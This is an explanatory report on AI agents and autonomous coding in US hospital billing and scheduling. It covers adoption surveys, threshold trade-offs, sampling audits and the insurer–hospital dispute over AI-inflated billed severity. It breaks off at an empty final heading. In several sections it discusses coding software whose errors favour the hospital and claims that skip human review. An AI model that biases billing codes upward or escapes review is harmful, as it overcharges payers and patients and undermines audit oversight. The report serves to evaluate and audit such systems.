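# AI agents in hospital billing, scheduling and security: what they decide on their own and how to check them

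## How hospital administration works and what it means for software to act in it

Hospital administration is the work around treatment, which includes booking patients, finding out who will pay for their care, billing for it, and keeping the hospital's computers and networks running. Clerks, nurses, coders and security analysts have long done most of it by hand, using software to keep records. Vendors now sell software that does parts of the work itself, such as picking a billing code, phoning a patient, answering an insurer or disconnecting a suspect machine from the network. Some of these products wait for a person to approve each step and others do not, and most questions about running them safely involve that difference.

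In the United States, much of this work belongs to the revenue cycle, the steps by which a hospital gets paid for a visit, from booking to final payment. McKinsey's *Agentic AI and the race to a touchless revenue cycle* (January 2026) puts the cost of the revenue cycle at 3 to 4 percent of revenue for a large health system, and at more than $140 billion a year for all American systems. It also forecasts that AI could cut the cost of collecting payment by 30 to 60 percent. This is a projection from a firm that advises on such projects, not a measured saving, but it helps explain why hospitals are buying AI.

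### One visit, from booking to payment

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan at a hospital's outpatient department for a patient with a sore knee. A scheduler finds a slot, but the choice is limited because the department has already fixed which hours go to which scans and the doctor has marked how urgent the order is. A registrar then takes the patient's details and insurance card and matches them to an existing record or opens a new one. Next, the hospital's system queries the payer (the insurer or public program that pays the hospital's claim), which reports whether the policy is active and roughly what the patient will owe. If the patient has two policies, a clerk works out which one pays first.

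Many payers will not pay for an MRI unless the hospital gets their approval before the scan, which is called prior authorization. Staff at the hospital or the doctor's office decide whether the scan needs authorization, gather the notes that justify it and send them to the payer. A nurse or physician reviewer at the payer then approves the request, refuses it or asks for more information. *The Revenue Cycle of the Future* (Loeffler, 2026), a report for the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, the trade body of hospital finance staff), describes the traditional process as a series of phone calls and emails among administrators, physicians and patients.

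After the scan, a radiologist interprets it and records the findings. Medical coding then translates the record of the visit into the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that set the payment. A trained coder usually does this, though doctors often code ordinary office visits themselves. The procedure code for a scan follows almost directly from the order, but an office visit requires more judgment because someone has to decide how complex it was, and the price rises with complexity. Upcoding is billing for more severe illness or more costly care than the record supports. When a note is ambiguous, a careful coder asks the doctor instead of guessing.

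A biller assembles the codes into a claim, fixes any errors the billing software flags, and sends it to the payer. The payer either pays the claim in full or refuses to pay some or all of it, which is called a denial. A denials specialist at the hospital then decides whether to correct and resend the claim, appeal, or give up the money. Finally, the billing office bills the patient for the share that insurance leaves them to pay, and decides who gets a payment plan, who qualifies for charity care, and which debts go to a collector.

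People in the field divide this work into front end, middle and back end, but they don't all draw the boundaries in the same place. HFMA's survey categories put prior authorization in the middle, while other surveys group it with the insurance check at the front, so the same AI tool may be called "front-end" at one hospital and "mid-cycle" at another. More importantly, mistakes at one stage cause problems at later ones. For example, a clerk who mistypes a policy number in March causes a denial in April. Colleen Hall of Kodiak Solutions, a supplier to hospital finance departments, told Loeffler that people in the field generally spend 75 percent or more of their time on problems that began at an earlier stage. That figure is an impression from sales conversations, but it fits the way the work is structured.

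It also complicates McKinsey's advice to start with agents at the back end. McKinsey's reasons are sensible. Following up unpaid claims, working denials and posting payments follow clear rules, take a lot of labor and seldom affect patients directly, whereas scheduling deals with patients and documentation involves clinical decisions. The risk to patients is therefore lower, but the risk to the hospital's finances and legal position may not be, since software that resubmits claims quickly can also repeat an upstream error quickly.

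### Four kinds of software

Hospitals have automated parts of their administration for decades. Much confusion comes from using "AI" for programs that work in quite different ways.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person wrote. A typical rule holds any MRI claim that has no authorization number. The same claim always gets the same treatment, and when the result is wrong, someone can read the rule to see why.

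A predictive model learns from past cases and produces a number, such as the chance that a given patient will miss Tuesday's appointment. The number has no effect until it is used. A clerk may use it to decide whom to phone, or a fixed rule may use it to double-book the slot. The survey form of the American Hospital Association (2026), the hospitals' main trade body, gives "propensity to pay", the likelihood that a patient will pay the bill, as its billing example.

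Optimization software takes a goal and a list of constraints that someone has entered and searches for the arrangement that scores best. It can assign operating room time to keep idle hours and overtime low, given the surgeons' requests, the rooms and the staffed hours. If the score leaves out patients' waiting time, the program will make patients wait longer whenever that improves the score, and it won't flag the trade-off.

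An agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. *AI agents in clinical practice*, an evidence map by Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), contrasts agents with earlier tools. When asked for help with an appointment, an older tool returns a list of contacts, while an agent finds the contacts, calls the clinics and checks the calendar. One of its examples is Zocdoc's voice agent, which talks callers through booking an appointment and remembers their preferences. Agents reach other systems through programming interfaces or, where a payer's website offers none, by clicking and typing on the ordinary screens as a clerk does. Agents that work through the screens are called computer-use agents.

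*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four features: steps whose results shape the next step, calls to outside tools or databases, memory carried from step to step, or several modules that divide the work. It excludes systems that only produce a single prediction or answer. This definition is reasonable for sorting research papers, but a program that looks up one database and then drafts a letter could meet it. A hospital therefore can't learn much about how much a product does unsupervised from the word "agentic" on a brochure.

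It gives even less information about whether the product works. The evidence map grades each agent from E0, for no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, for a trial or near-trial with outcomes that matter to patients. All six agents it lists for billing questions, scheduling, front-desk calls, general administration and prior authorization are graded E0, and the evidence for them comes from vendors' statements or press coverage.

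Real products mix the four kinds. A booking product might use a predictive model to guess who will not turn up, an optimizer to arrange the calendar and an agent to call the patient. The kind of software does not determine how freely it acts. Software that follows fixed rules has sent bills and posted payments for years without anyone approving each one. Agents differ from it in that nobody wrote down in advance exactly what they will do.

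### Four degrees of autonomy

How freely a product acts needs its own scale. At the lowest degree, a program *suggests* an answer, which the person doing the work can use or ignore. In computer-assisted coding, for example, the program proposes codes and the coder picks.

A program *acts after approval* when it prepares the whole action but a person must release it before it takes effect. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, describes assistants inside records systems that draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to review. A tool from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, similarly drafts appeal letters for denied claims. Epic says about 1,000 hospitals use the tool, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*.

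The next degree is software that *acts and is reviewed later*. eClinicalWorks, another records vendor, offers a function that reads incoming faxes and matches laboratory results to patients' charts. It files the results first, so it belongs at this degree if someone checks the matches afterwards. If nobody does, it *acts without routine review*, which is the highest degree.

"No-touch" coding is the clearest example of software acting without routine review. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI evolution begins to pave way for autonomous revenue cycle*, vendors now sell agents that turn clinical notes into billing codes for certain cases, with no person in the process. These cases are called touchless. Cases the software cannot finish go to a person, a handover called an escalation.

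Coding appears at both ends of this scale because the degree of autonomy depends on how each hospital uses the software, not on the product itself. If a hospital has its coders audit a sample of the no-touch claims every week, the software acts first and its work is reviewed later. If the audit lapses in a busy month, the same software again acts without routine review, even though nobody has changed a setting.

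"Touchless" also describes individual cases and hardly ever whole departments. McKinsey expects people to keep handling exceptions and compliance, despite its article's title. Clay Pemberton of the consultancy Huron told TechTarget that an autonomous revenue cycle may mean automating 80 percent of tasks and leaving 20 percent to staff, though this is a rule of thumb. Opinions on timing differ more. Abhinav Shashank, who runs the vendor Innovaccer, says it will take up to three years. Prashant Karamchandani of the consultancy Chartis expects autonomous functions within three to five years but thinks true autonomy may take more than a decade, because payers keep changing their rules and clinicians keep changing what they enter into the system. His reasoning seems stronger, at least for the hard cases, because software can learn a payer's rules but the hospital does not control when they change.

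### Who supplies the software

According to McKinsey's article, most deployments of agents in healthcare so far have been with outside technology vendors, and the few health systems that have deployed their own use them for separate tasks. McKinsey gives no count, so these claims are best read as the view of a firm with many hospital clients.

Most such software is vendor-managed, meaning that the vendor hosts it, updates it and often monitors it. The program typically runs on the vendor's servers or on cloud machines the vendor rents, and the underlying language model may come from another company. The hospital sends out patient records and gets back codes, letters or completed actions. The vendor decides when a new version is ready and, depending on the contract, when it goes live. A hospital can therefore end up running a different version from the one it tested without having chosen to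 switch.

The most direct way for a hospital to get this software is through the electronic health record system it already owns. A new function comes with a regular update, and a manager switches it on, often without the scrutiny that a separate purchase would get. Hospitals also buy software separately from outside vendors. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among hospitals with generative AI (software that produces text or other content, including language models), 85 percent had tools from third parties, 61 percent had tools from their records vendor and 29 percent had tools they built themselves. For predictive models, the records vendor was the most common source, at 74 percent.

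Convenience seems to affect whether hospitals adopt AI. Hospitals with AI from their records vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than hospitals without it, after the researchers adjusted for size, finances and other traits. Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI of either sort. This is what we would expect if turning on an installed function is easier than buying a new one. However, a survey at one point in time cannot show that convenience is the cause, and hospitals keen on AI may simply choose Epic.

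Outsourcing is the least visible way for AI agents to enter hospital administration, because a contractor may use agents that its client never sees. The hospital could then report in good faith that it has no AI in its coding. In Guidehouse's *2026 Revenue Cycle Management Trends* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that itself runs billing for hospitals, 67 percent of respondents used a vendor for following up unpaid claims, 50 percent for coding and 39 percent for denials and appeals, but only 9 percent for scheduling and registration. Outsourcing is not declining. In McKinsey's *Healthcare revenue cycle management at a strategic turning point*, a 2025 survey, 60 percent of respondents expected to change their outsourcing, three quarters of those meant to expand it, and only 6 percent planned to cut back because of technology.

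Vendors charge a subscription, a fee per claim or call, or a share of the money they bring in. In its survey article, McKinsey urges hospitals to write shared gains and losses into their contracts and recommends vendors with "performance-based pricing" to investors. Paying by results protects a hospital from spending money on a useless product, but it also gives the vendor a reason to prefer higher-paying billing codes. Paying a share of collections also carries legal risks.

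### How many hospitals use it

The best counts come from a survey of hospitals' technology that the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has worked on with the American Hospital Association since 2008. According to a 2025 ONC brief, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their records system in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses, rising from 36 to 61 percent and from 51 to 67 percent over the same period.

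Those last figures, from ONC's 2024 data, are shares of the hospitals that already used predictive AI. As shares of all hospitals, they come to about 43 percent for billing and 48 percent for scheduling. Richwine and colleagues report that 53 percent of all hospitals used it for each task in 2025, so use probably rose. The comparison is rough because the 2025 survey also counted tools outside the records system.

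Adoption figures for generative AI need the same care. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI inside their records system in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent, close to double in one year. Richwine and colleagues give 77 percent for 2025 and describe it as more than double, but that figure includes tools outside the records system. Most of the growth came from software that writes up the doctor's conversation with the patient, not from billing or booking.

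None of these numbers shows how many hospitals let software act. The billing question asks about AI to "simplify or automate billing procedures", with propensity to pay as the example, so a hospital that only ranks its debtors by a score can answer yes. Another question asks about AI to "generate or suggest billing codes from the chart", and 45 percent of hospitals said yes. A hospital where coders choose from suggested codes would give the same answer as one where software codes and sends claims without anyone handling them. Similarly, the 30 percent that use AI to generate prior authorizations are counted whether a person or the software submits the request.

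Surveys by trade bodies, consultancies and vendors ask more directly about the revenue cycle or agents, but their samples are smaller and their wording is looser. HFMA was involved in the Guidehouse survey, the poll in Loeffler's report, and a survey with the vendor AKASA, which Fierce Healthcare covered in *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges*. Microsoft and the Health Management Academy surveyed hospital executives about agents (Becker's Hospital Review, *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*, 2026), and Deloitte surveyed hospitals and insurers together on the same subject (Becker's Hospital Review, *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment*).

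| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share | Where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HFMA and AKASA, 2025 | 519 finance and revenue cycle leaders | Exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI in the revenue cycle | 80% | Fierce Healthcare; HIT Consultant |
| A later HFMA-partnered survey | Health systems | Using generative AI in the revenue cycle | 37% (48% of large systems) | HIT Consultant |
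| HFMA and Guidehouse, late 2025 | 191 executives | AI or automation for single tasks / across the revenue cycle | 39% / 2% | Guidehouse |
| HFMA, February 2026 | 95 finance professionals | AI pilots in select areas / AI at scale across several functions | 53% / 27% | Loeffler |
| Deloitte, September 2025 | 100 executives, half from health plans | Building or implementing agents | 61% | Becker's Hospital Review |
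| Microsoft and Health Management Academy, published January 2026 | Senior hospital executives | Piloting or testing agents / agents in live workflows | 43% / 3% | Becker's Hospital Review |

HFMA's 27 percent "at scale" and Guidehouse's 2 percent "integrated" come from polls a few months apart. Sampling error accounts for part of the gap, since 27 percent of HFMA's 95 respondents is about 26 people and 2 percent of Guidehouse's is three or four. I would not put much weight on either figure alone.

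The wording probably explains more, because a hospital with one tool for coding, one for denials and one for authorizations could truthfully answer "single tasks" to Guidehouse and "several functions" to HFMA.

Reports also drop qualifiers when they repeat adoption figures. *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026), a release by the market research firm Eliciting Insights on 120 health systems, says 75 percent are "using or planning to use" at least one AI application. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes the same 75 percent as "now using" one. Older figures combine different kinds of software. The American Hospital Association's *3 Ways AI Can Improve Revenue-Cycle Management* cites an earlier AKASA and HFMA poll in which 74 percent of hospitals had some revenue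 cycle automation, including fixed-rule robots, while 46 percent had AI.

The 3 percent with agents in live workflows is the best indication in the table of how often software acts. Microsoft sells agents and had no obvious reason to understate the figure. It is old for this field, and the true share in late 2026 is very likely higher. Deloitte's 61 percent is consistent with it, because "building or implementing" includes projects that have not touched a real claim, and half of Deloitte's respondents worked for insurers. Even a live agent may need approval at every step, so the 3 percent should not be read as the share of hospitals where software acts alone.

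If anything, expectations for the highest degree of autonomy have fallen. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, about half of respondents believed that autonomous coding could handle more than 35 percent of outpatient coding. A year later, only a third expected it to reach 30 percent.

Counts of hospitals using AI agents may improve because the American Hospital Association's 2026 survey form adds a line for "agentic AI" that can "complete tasks autonomously (e.g., scheduling agent)". The answers will distinguish agents from AI that produces scores or drafts, but they won't show whether the agents have a reviewer.

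Nearly all of this evidence is American, for two reasons. American hospitals bill many payers claim by claim, each with its own rules, so they have an unusually large clerical workforce to automate and an industry that sells to it. The federal government also pays for a regular survey in which every hospital is asked the same questions. Where a national budget or a single public insurer funds hospitals, much of this billing work is smaller or takes another form, so American results on coding and denials carry over poorly. Results on booking and network security should carry over better, since hospitals everywhere need to schedule appointments and protect their networks.

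## Coding and billing a visit without human review

Autonomous, or no-touch, coding removes the human coder from visits the program can finish coding itself, so a claim can reach the payer before anyone at the hospital has looked at its codes. In *What Healthcare Leaders Need to Know About Autonomous Medical Coding*, an article for the vendor Nym, Dubuis (2025) says this distinguishes it from computer-assisted coding. The safety of autonomous coding depends on how often the program miscodes the visits it completes and whether its mistakes tend to raise the bill.

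### From the doctor's note to the claim

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The doctor examines her, orders a chest X-ray, writes "probable pneumonia" in the note and sends her home with antibiotics. When the doctor signs the note, the records system sends the note, orders and test results to the coding software.

The software first picks out the statements that affect the bill. It has to separate what the patient has now from what she had years ago, what the doctor ruled out and what runs in her family. It also has to apply coding rules that don't follow from the medical facts. American rules let a hospital code a "probable" diagnosis as though it were certain when an inpatient goes home, but they forbid this for outpatient and emergency visits. So the correct codes here are those for cough and fever, even if the woman almost certainly has pneumonia.

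Next, the software has to find candidate codes. The American diagnosis list has more than 70,000 codes, and a language model working from memory can easily get a digit wrong or invent a code. A common remedy is to search the list for likely matches and let the model choose among them. *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a 2026 benchmark, tested this choice with 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese and a code set for primary care. Of 33 models, 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model assigns wrong codes or misses right ones. Better search could add up to 4 points, presumably because a model can't choose a code that the search left out.

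The software scores the candidate codes and applies fixed rules to check, for example, whether the payer accepts two codes on the same claim and whether the diagnosis justifies the X-ray. An emergency visit also needs a level from one to five, based on how complex the doctor's decisions were.

In the last step, the software turns these scores into a confidence figure for the visit and compares it with a threshold. If the figure is above the threshold, the claim goes straight to billing; otherwise, the visit goes to a human coder, typically with the candidate codes attached. According to Nym's product page, *Medical Coding, Simplified*, every coding decision leaves an audit trail. An auditor can use such a trail to trace a code back to a sentence in the note, but it is less helpful for finding codes the software missed.

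### Raising and lowering the threshold

The threshold determines how much work the software saves the coders and how many wrong claims the hospital sends. The invented figures below show this tradeoff for a hospital with 100,000 visits a year.

| Threshold | Touchless visits | Share of these that are wrong | Wrong claims | Visits left for coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 40,000 | 1% | 400 | 60,000 |
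| Middle | 60,000 | 2% | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| Low | 80,000 | 4% | 3,200 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one spares the coders 20,000 visits and adds 800 wrong claims, an error rate of 4 percent among the extra visits. Lowering it again to the low setting spares them another 20,000 visits but adds 2,000 wrong claims, or 10 percent. The average error rate at the low setting is only 4 percent because it includes the easier visits, so a hospital considering a lower threshold should ask for the error rate among the visits it would add.

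Coders make mistakes too, so a fair comparison uses their error rate on the same visits. If they would get 5 percent of those last 20,000 visits wrong, the low setting adds a net 1,000 wrong claims, which the hospital can weigh against the wages it saves.

All of this assumes that the confidence score is accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 visits scored at 95 percent are coded correctly. A hospital can check this only on its own notes. The score can become less accurate when a department changes its note template or when the yearly revision of the diagnosis codes takes effect in October. A high score also doesn't protect against errors in the note itself. If a doctor copies forward a diagnosis that the patient no longer has, the software can code it with high confidence. The hospital should also know who can change the confidence threshold, since a vendor paid for each claim that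 skips human review gains from a lower one.

### Why imaging and emergency visits came first

KLAS, a firm that surveys hospitals about the software they buy, found in 2025 that autonomous coding was most common in radiology and emergency departments. Radiology suits it because the order largely determines the procedure code and the evidence is one short report in a predictable form. Pathology is similar, since each report lists the specimens with a diagnosis for each, and the specimens and the tests on them largely determine the charge. Emergency visits take more judgment, but each one produces a fairly self-contained note, and the same complaints recur daily, so there are many past cases to learn from.

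These departments also bill for many fairly cheap services, so a coder's time is expensive relative to the claim and a single error costs little. The record of a hospital stay, by contrast, may contain hundreds of pages written by dozens of people, and one extra diagnosis can change the payment by thousands of dollars.

### What vendors and their customers report

The most complete public figures are for Your Health, an organization in the American Southeast that provides primary and specialty care mainly to older people. In October 2025 it began using software from the vendor Fathom in its clinics, in assisted living facilities and for telehealth. Fathom says the software codes 95.5 percent of visits with no person involved, and that coding accuracy rose from 96.3 to 98.3 percent. HIT Consultant, covering the announcement, reports a volume of more than a million visits a year and says payment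 now arrives two days sooner.

These are the vendor's numbers, and the accuracy rate could refer to visits or to codes. If 98.3 percent of touchless visits are coded correctly, about 16,000 of some 955,000 go out with errors each year. If 98.3 percent of codes are correct and a typical visit has four, only about 93 percent of visits have no error (0.983⁴), and about 63,000 have at least one. A buyer should ask which rate a vendor means, who checked the codes, and whether the checkers could see the software's codes before choosing their own.

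Nym showcases its work in the emergency department at Inova, a health system in Northern Virginia. Nym says its engine assigns codes there and elsewhere with "zero human intervention". Dubuis claims that autonomous coding is more than 95 percent accurate, but this is a general claim, not a measurement at Inova. If accuracy were exactly 95 percent, the hospital in the table above would send out 3,000 wrong touchless claims a year at the middle setting.

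Auburn Community Hospital, a 99-bed hospital in New York State, is an older example with less autonomy. It has combined fixed-rule software robots, language processing and machine learning for about a decade. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that its coders became over 40 percent more productive and that the number of discharged patients with unfinished bills fell by half. The hospital credits AI, but so much changed over that period that it is hard to know how much the coding software contributed.

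Customers' opinions provide a partial check on the vendors. KLAS found that customers of every vendor it compared reported gaps in what the products could do. These vendors included Nym, Fathom and CodaMetrix, which says it works with over 30 health systems in 27 states. Nym's customers wanted more transparency. All the customers still wanted to use autonomous coding more widely. Customer satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy, though, because a finance department may be satisfied with software whose mistakes favor the hospital.

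### What researchers have measured

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at AI documentation and coding tools in July 2026 and found relatively few independent studies of their accuracy, according to National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding*. Most published research tests language models on sets of notes or phrases, which shows how hard the task is but not how well a given product does it.

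Early results were poor. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, a 2025 paper on German cancer records, describes a test of two older and much smaller language models on hospital discharge notes. About 40 percent of the codes the models assigned were right, and they found fewer than 20 percent of the codes they should have assigned. The paper also notes that even GPT-4 could struggle with billing codes.

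Training a model on the code list itself makes it much more accurate. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, a 2025 study, researchers trained GPT-4o mini and a version of the open model Llama on 74,260 pairs of a code and its description. Exact matches rose from under 1 percent to 97 percent. The researchers then trained the models further on varied wording and tested them on real clinical notes, where 69.2 percent of the answers matched exactly and 87.2 percent fell in the right category. A wrong code in the right category may miss which knee was injured or how severe a condition was, and such details can decide the payment.

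Stronger models have come out since, so higher scores may now be possible. The gap between scores on the tidy test and on real notes is the more lasting finding, and a reason to distrust any accuracy figure a vendor obtained on clean examples.

The 69 percent accuracy in the study and the 98 percent in the press release could both be right, because the study scored the models on every note, while an autonomous product only has to be right about the visits it codes without review. Even mediocre software can make few errors on those visits if it can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong and send them to a person. This explanation fits a product that codes 60 percent of visits on its own, but it is harder to apply to Your Health, where only 4.5 percent of visits go to a person. Fathom's software must be far better at coding than the models in the study, its notes must be far easier, or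 the two figures must measure accuracy in different ways.

Checking software's codes also requires deciding which code is right. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 brain tumor operations in Leipzig. The surgeon coded each operation first and the hospital's coders then settled the final version, so there were already two human answers before GPT-4o supplied another. The German cancer paper points out that hospital coders aim for the combination of codes that brings the best payment. Software that learns from a hospital's past claims, or that the vendor grades against them, will score well by reproducing whatever habits those claims contain.

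### Auditing touchless claims

A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking its own claims. In the middle row of the table, 2 percent of the 60,000 touchless visits, or 1,200, are wrong. A hospital in that position doesn't know its error rate. To estimate it, the hospital draws 300 touchless claims at random, and experienced coders recode each visit from the chart without seeing the software's answer.

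If they find no errors in the 300 claims, the software may still be making some. If the true error rate were 1 percent, each claim would have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 are right would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. A sample of 300 claims with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it can't rule out lower rates. In this hospital, a 1 percent error rate would mean 600 wrong claims a year.

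When every sampled claim is clean, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean claims. Each department's limit depends on its own sample. If one clinic supplied only 15 of the 300 claims and all were clean, its error rate could still be as high as 18 percent.

At the true error rate of 2 percent, an audit of 300 would find six errors on average and would find none only about once in 400 audits. A random audit of this size is therefore quite good at catching the problem. Auditors who look only at expensive claims, or only at claims the payer has refused, learn little about the rest. Payers have no reason to refuse a claim that bills too little, and they may well pay one that bills too much.

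The effect of the 1,200 errors depends on whether they raise or lower the bill. If each is off by $80, and half are too high and half too low, the hospital overcharges by $48,000 and undercharges by the same amount. Its total revenue is correct, although some payers and patients have paid too much. If all 1,200 are too high, the hospital has collected $96,000 it was not entitled to. The software is 98 percent accurate in both cases, but errors that all raise the bill look like upcoding. For claims to public programs, they can bring a duty to repay and possible liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against billing the government falsely.

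An audit should record the dollar amount and direction of each error, as well as the number of errors. Even a few errors can be informative. If overcharges and undercharges were equally likely, six errors would all go in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time, so a hospital that finds six overcharges and no undercharges has good reason to look further.

### The insurers' case that AI raises billed severity

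American insurers say errors in the hospitals' favor are now happening on a large scale. Their evidence mostly concerns hospital stays, for which the payer owes a flat sum set by the patient's diagnosis-related group. Many of these groups have higher-paying tiers for patients with complications or other serious conditions, and a single secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move a stay up a tier. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes tools that read the notes and suggest such diagnoses to the doctor or the coder. A person still makes the decision, so much of this dispute is about software at the lowest degree of autonomy.

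Ambient documentation tools, also called AI scribes, write up the doctor's conversation with the patient. They affect the bill before the visit is coded, because a fuller note can support more diagnoses and a higher visit level, whoever does the coding.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* gives the most detailed version of the insurers' case. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers. They used inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to track the share of admissions in the higher tiers. The share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest.

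To find out whether patients had become sicker, they looked at diagnoses of anemia from blood loss after childbirth and at transfusions, a common treatment for it that is reliably recorded in claims. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew most, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent.

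The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so their rise to around 8 percent could come from catching diagnoses they used to miss. This is a weaker explanation for the climb from 8 to 12 percent, because the other hospitals would then still be missing a third of their cases. The flat transfusion rate doesn't prove that the new diagnoses are false, since doctors often treat milder anemia with iron. But mild cases cost a hospital little extra, and the higher payment tier is meant to cover extra care.

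One Blue Cross plan audited charts at a hospital system where anemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for the condition. This is the insurers' best evidence of unsupported codes, though the plan picked an extreme outlier, used its own obstetrician and reported no comparison with older charts. The audit also partly supports the hospitals, because the true rate of anemia could have been as high as 4.7 percent of admissions (a fifth of 23.5 percent), well above the 2.9 percent coded in 2022. The hospital system may have missed some real cases that year and billed for many doubtful ones in 2024.

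In September 2026 BCBSA estimated the extra cost to its member plans at $942 million over two years. The share of inpatient cases billed as complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports that about 55,000 additional complex cases accounted for $653 million of the total, or about $11,800 per case. One unjustified diagnosis of this kind costs a payer as much as nearly 150 of the $80 errors in the audit example. The hospitals with the fastest growth billed more bowel operations as complex, but their rates of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations and their patients' lengths of stay were similar or lower.

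### How much of this is due to AI

The insurers' case that billed severity has risen faster than care is stronger than their case that AI is the reason. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, and treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant use of AI. But by the last quarter of 2023, the complex share at the fast-growing hospitals had already risen 7.4 percentage points, out of an eventual 13. The researchers also cite work that found the same drift under manual coding between 2012 and 2019, so something other than AI must have started it, though AI may have sped it up.

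Identifying the hospitals that use AI is also difficult. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* explains that the researchers looked for public announcements by a hospital or its vendor. In the 2025 survey that Richwine and colleagues analyzed, 45 percent of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes, and many of them presumably never announced it. This problem also affects the national figure of $2.3 billion over three years, which HFMA (2026) reports as spending driven by hospitals' AI. BCBSA says only that the spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

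The evidence on scribes has similar limits. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes research company Trilliant Health's analysis of office visits at six large hospitals and health systems that had announced AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, visits at all six shifted toward higher-paying levels. But the rules for choosing a level changed in January 2021, and the analysis had no comparison group of similar systems without scribes, so it can't separate the effect of scribes from the effect of the new rules.

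Some of the more persuasive evidence that AI raises revenue comes from those who sell or use it. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) covers a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. The report concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising costs, and cited a health system that gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one scribe vendor advertises, according to Wennberg and colleagues. Fathom credits more complete coding for a rise of 0.66 in Your Health's average risk adjustment factor, a score that helps set what Medicare pays for a patient and averages about 1.0. If the 0.66 is in points, it is a very large increase for one year.

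None of these sums proves upcoding. Doctors who spend less time typing may see more patients, and a hospital that used to leave out real diagnoses should earn more once it includes them.

### The hospitals' reply

The core of the hospitals' defense is that AI tools correct years of under-documentation. Billing companies made this argument in LaPointe's (2026) *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, and a provider-side expert told HFMA much the same. Nym's *How autonomous medical coding helps health systems reduce denials* offers a little support. It reports that one large health system recorded more codes for homelessness after installing Nym's engine in emergency medicine. Nym attributes the increase to the engine picking up these codes more consistently than coders had. This is a vendor's anecdote, but homelessness codes seldom change the payment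 for an emergency visit, so inventing them would have earned little money.

AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other explanations. The population is aging and has more chronic disease, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics and left sicker patients in the wards, and coding guidelines have changed. AHA reports that the average severity of hospital cases rose by about 5 percent from 2019 to 2024. Auburn credits AI with a 4.6 percent rise in the same index. Either AI contributed less to Auburn's increase than the hospital believes, or sicker patients don't fully explain the national increase.

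AHA's explanations fit a slow national trend better than they fit what the insurers found. An aging population has little to do with anemia in new mothers. Deliveries and major bowel operations still take place in hospitals, so the move of simpler care to clinics doesn't explain why more of these cases became complex. A change in national guidelines should affect neighboring hospitals alike, yet complex cases rose sharply at some and hardly at all at others. Razia Hashmi of BCBSA reaches a similar conclusion about the differences between hospitals, although *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes her as saying that "there may be an element of correct coding there".

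AHA's complaint about its accusers is fair, since insurers have faced lawsuits over adding diagnoses to raise their own Medicare payments, and some automatically cut hospitals' claims to a lower level. But AHA also says in its defense that "human validation remains essential" to sound coding, which is hard to reconcile with autonomous coding because touchless claims go out without that validation.

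### What a blinded re-review would show

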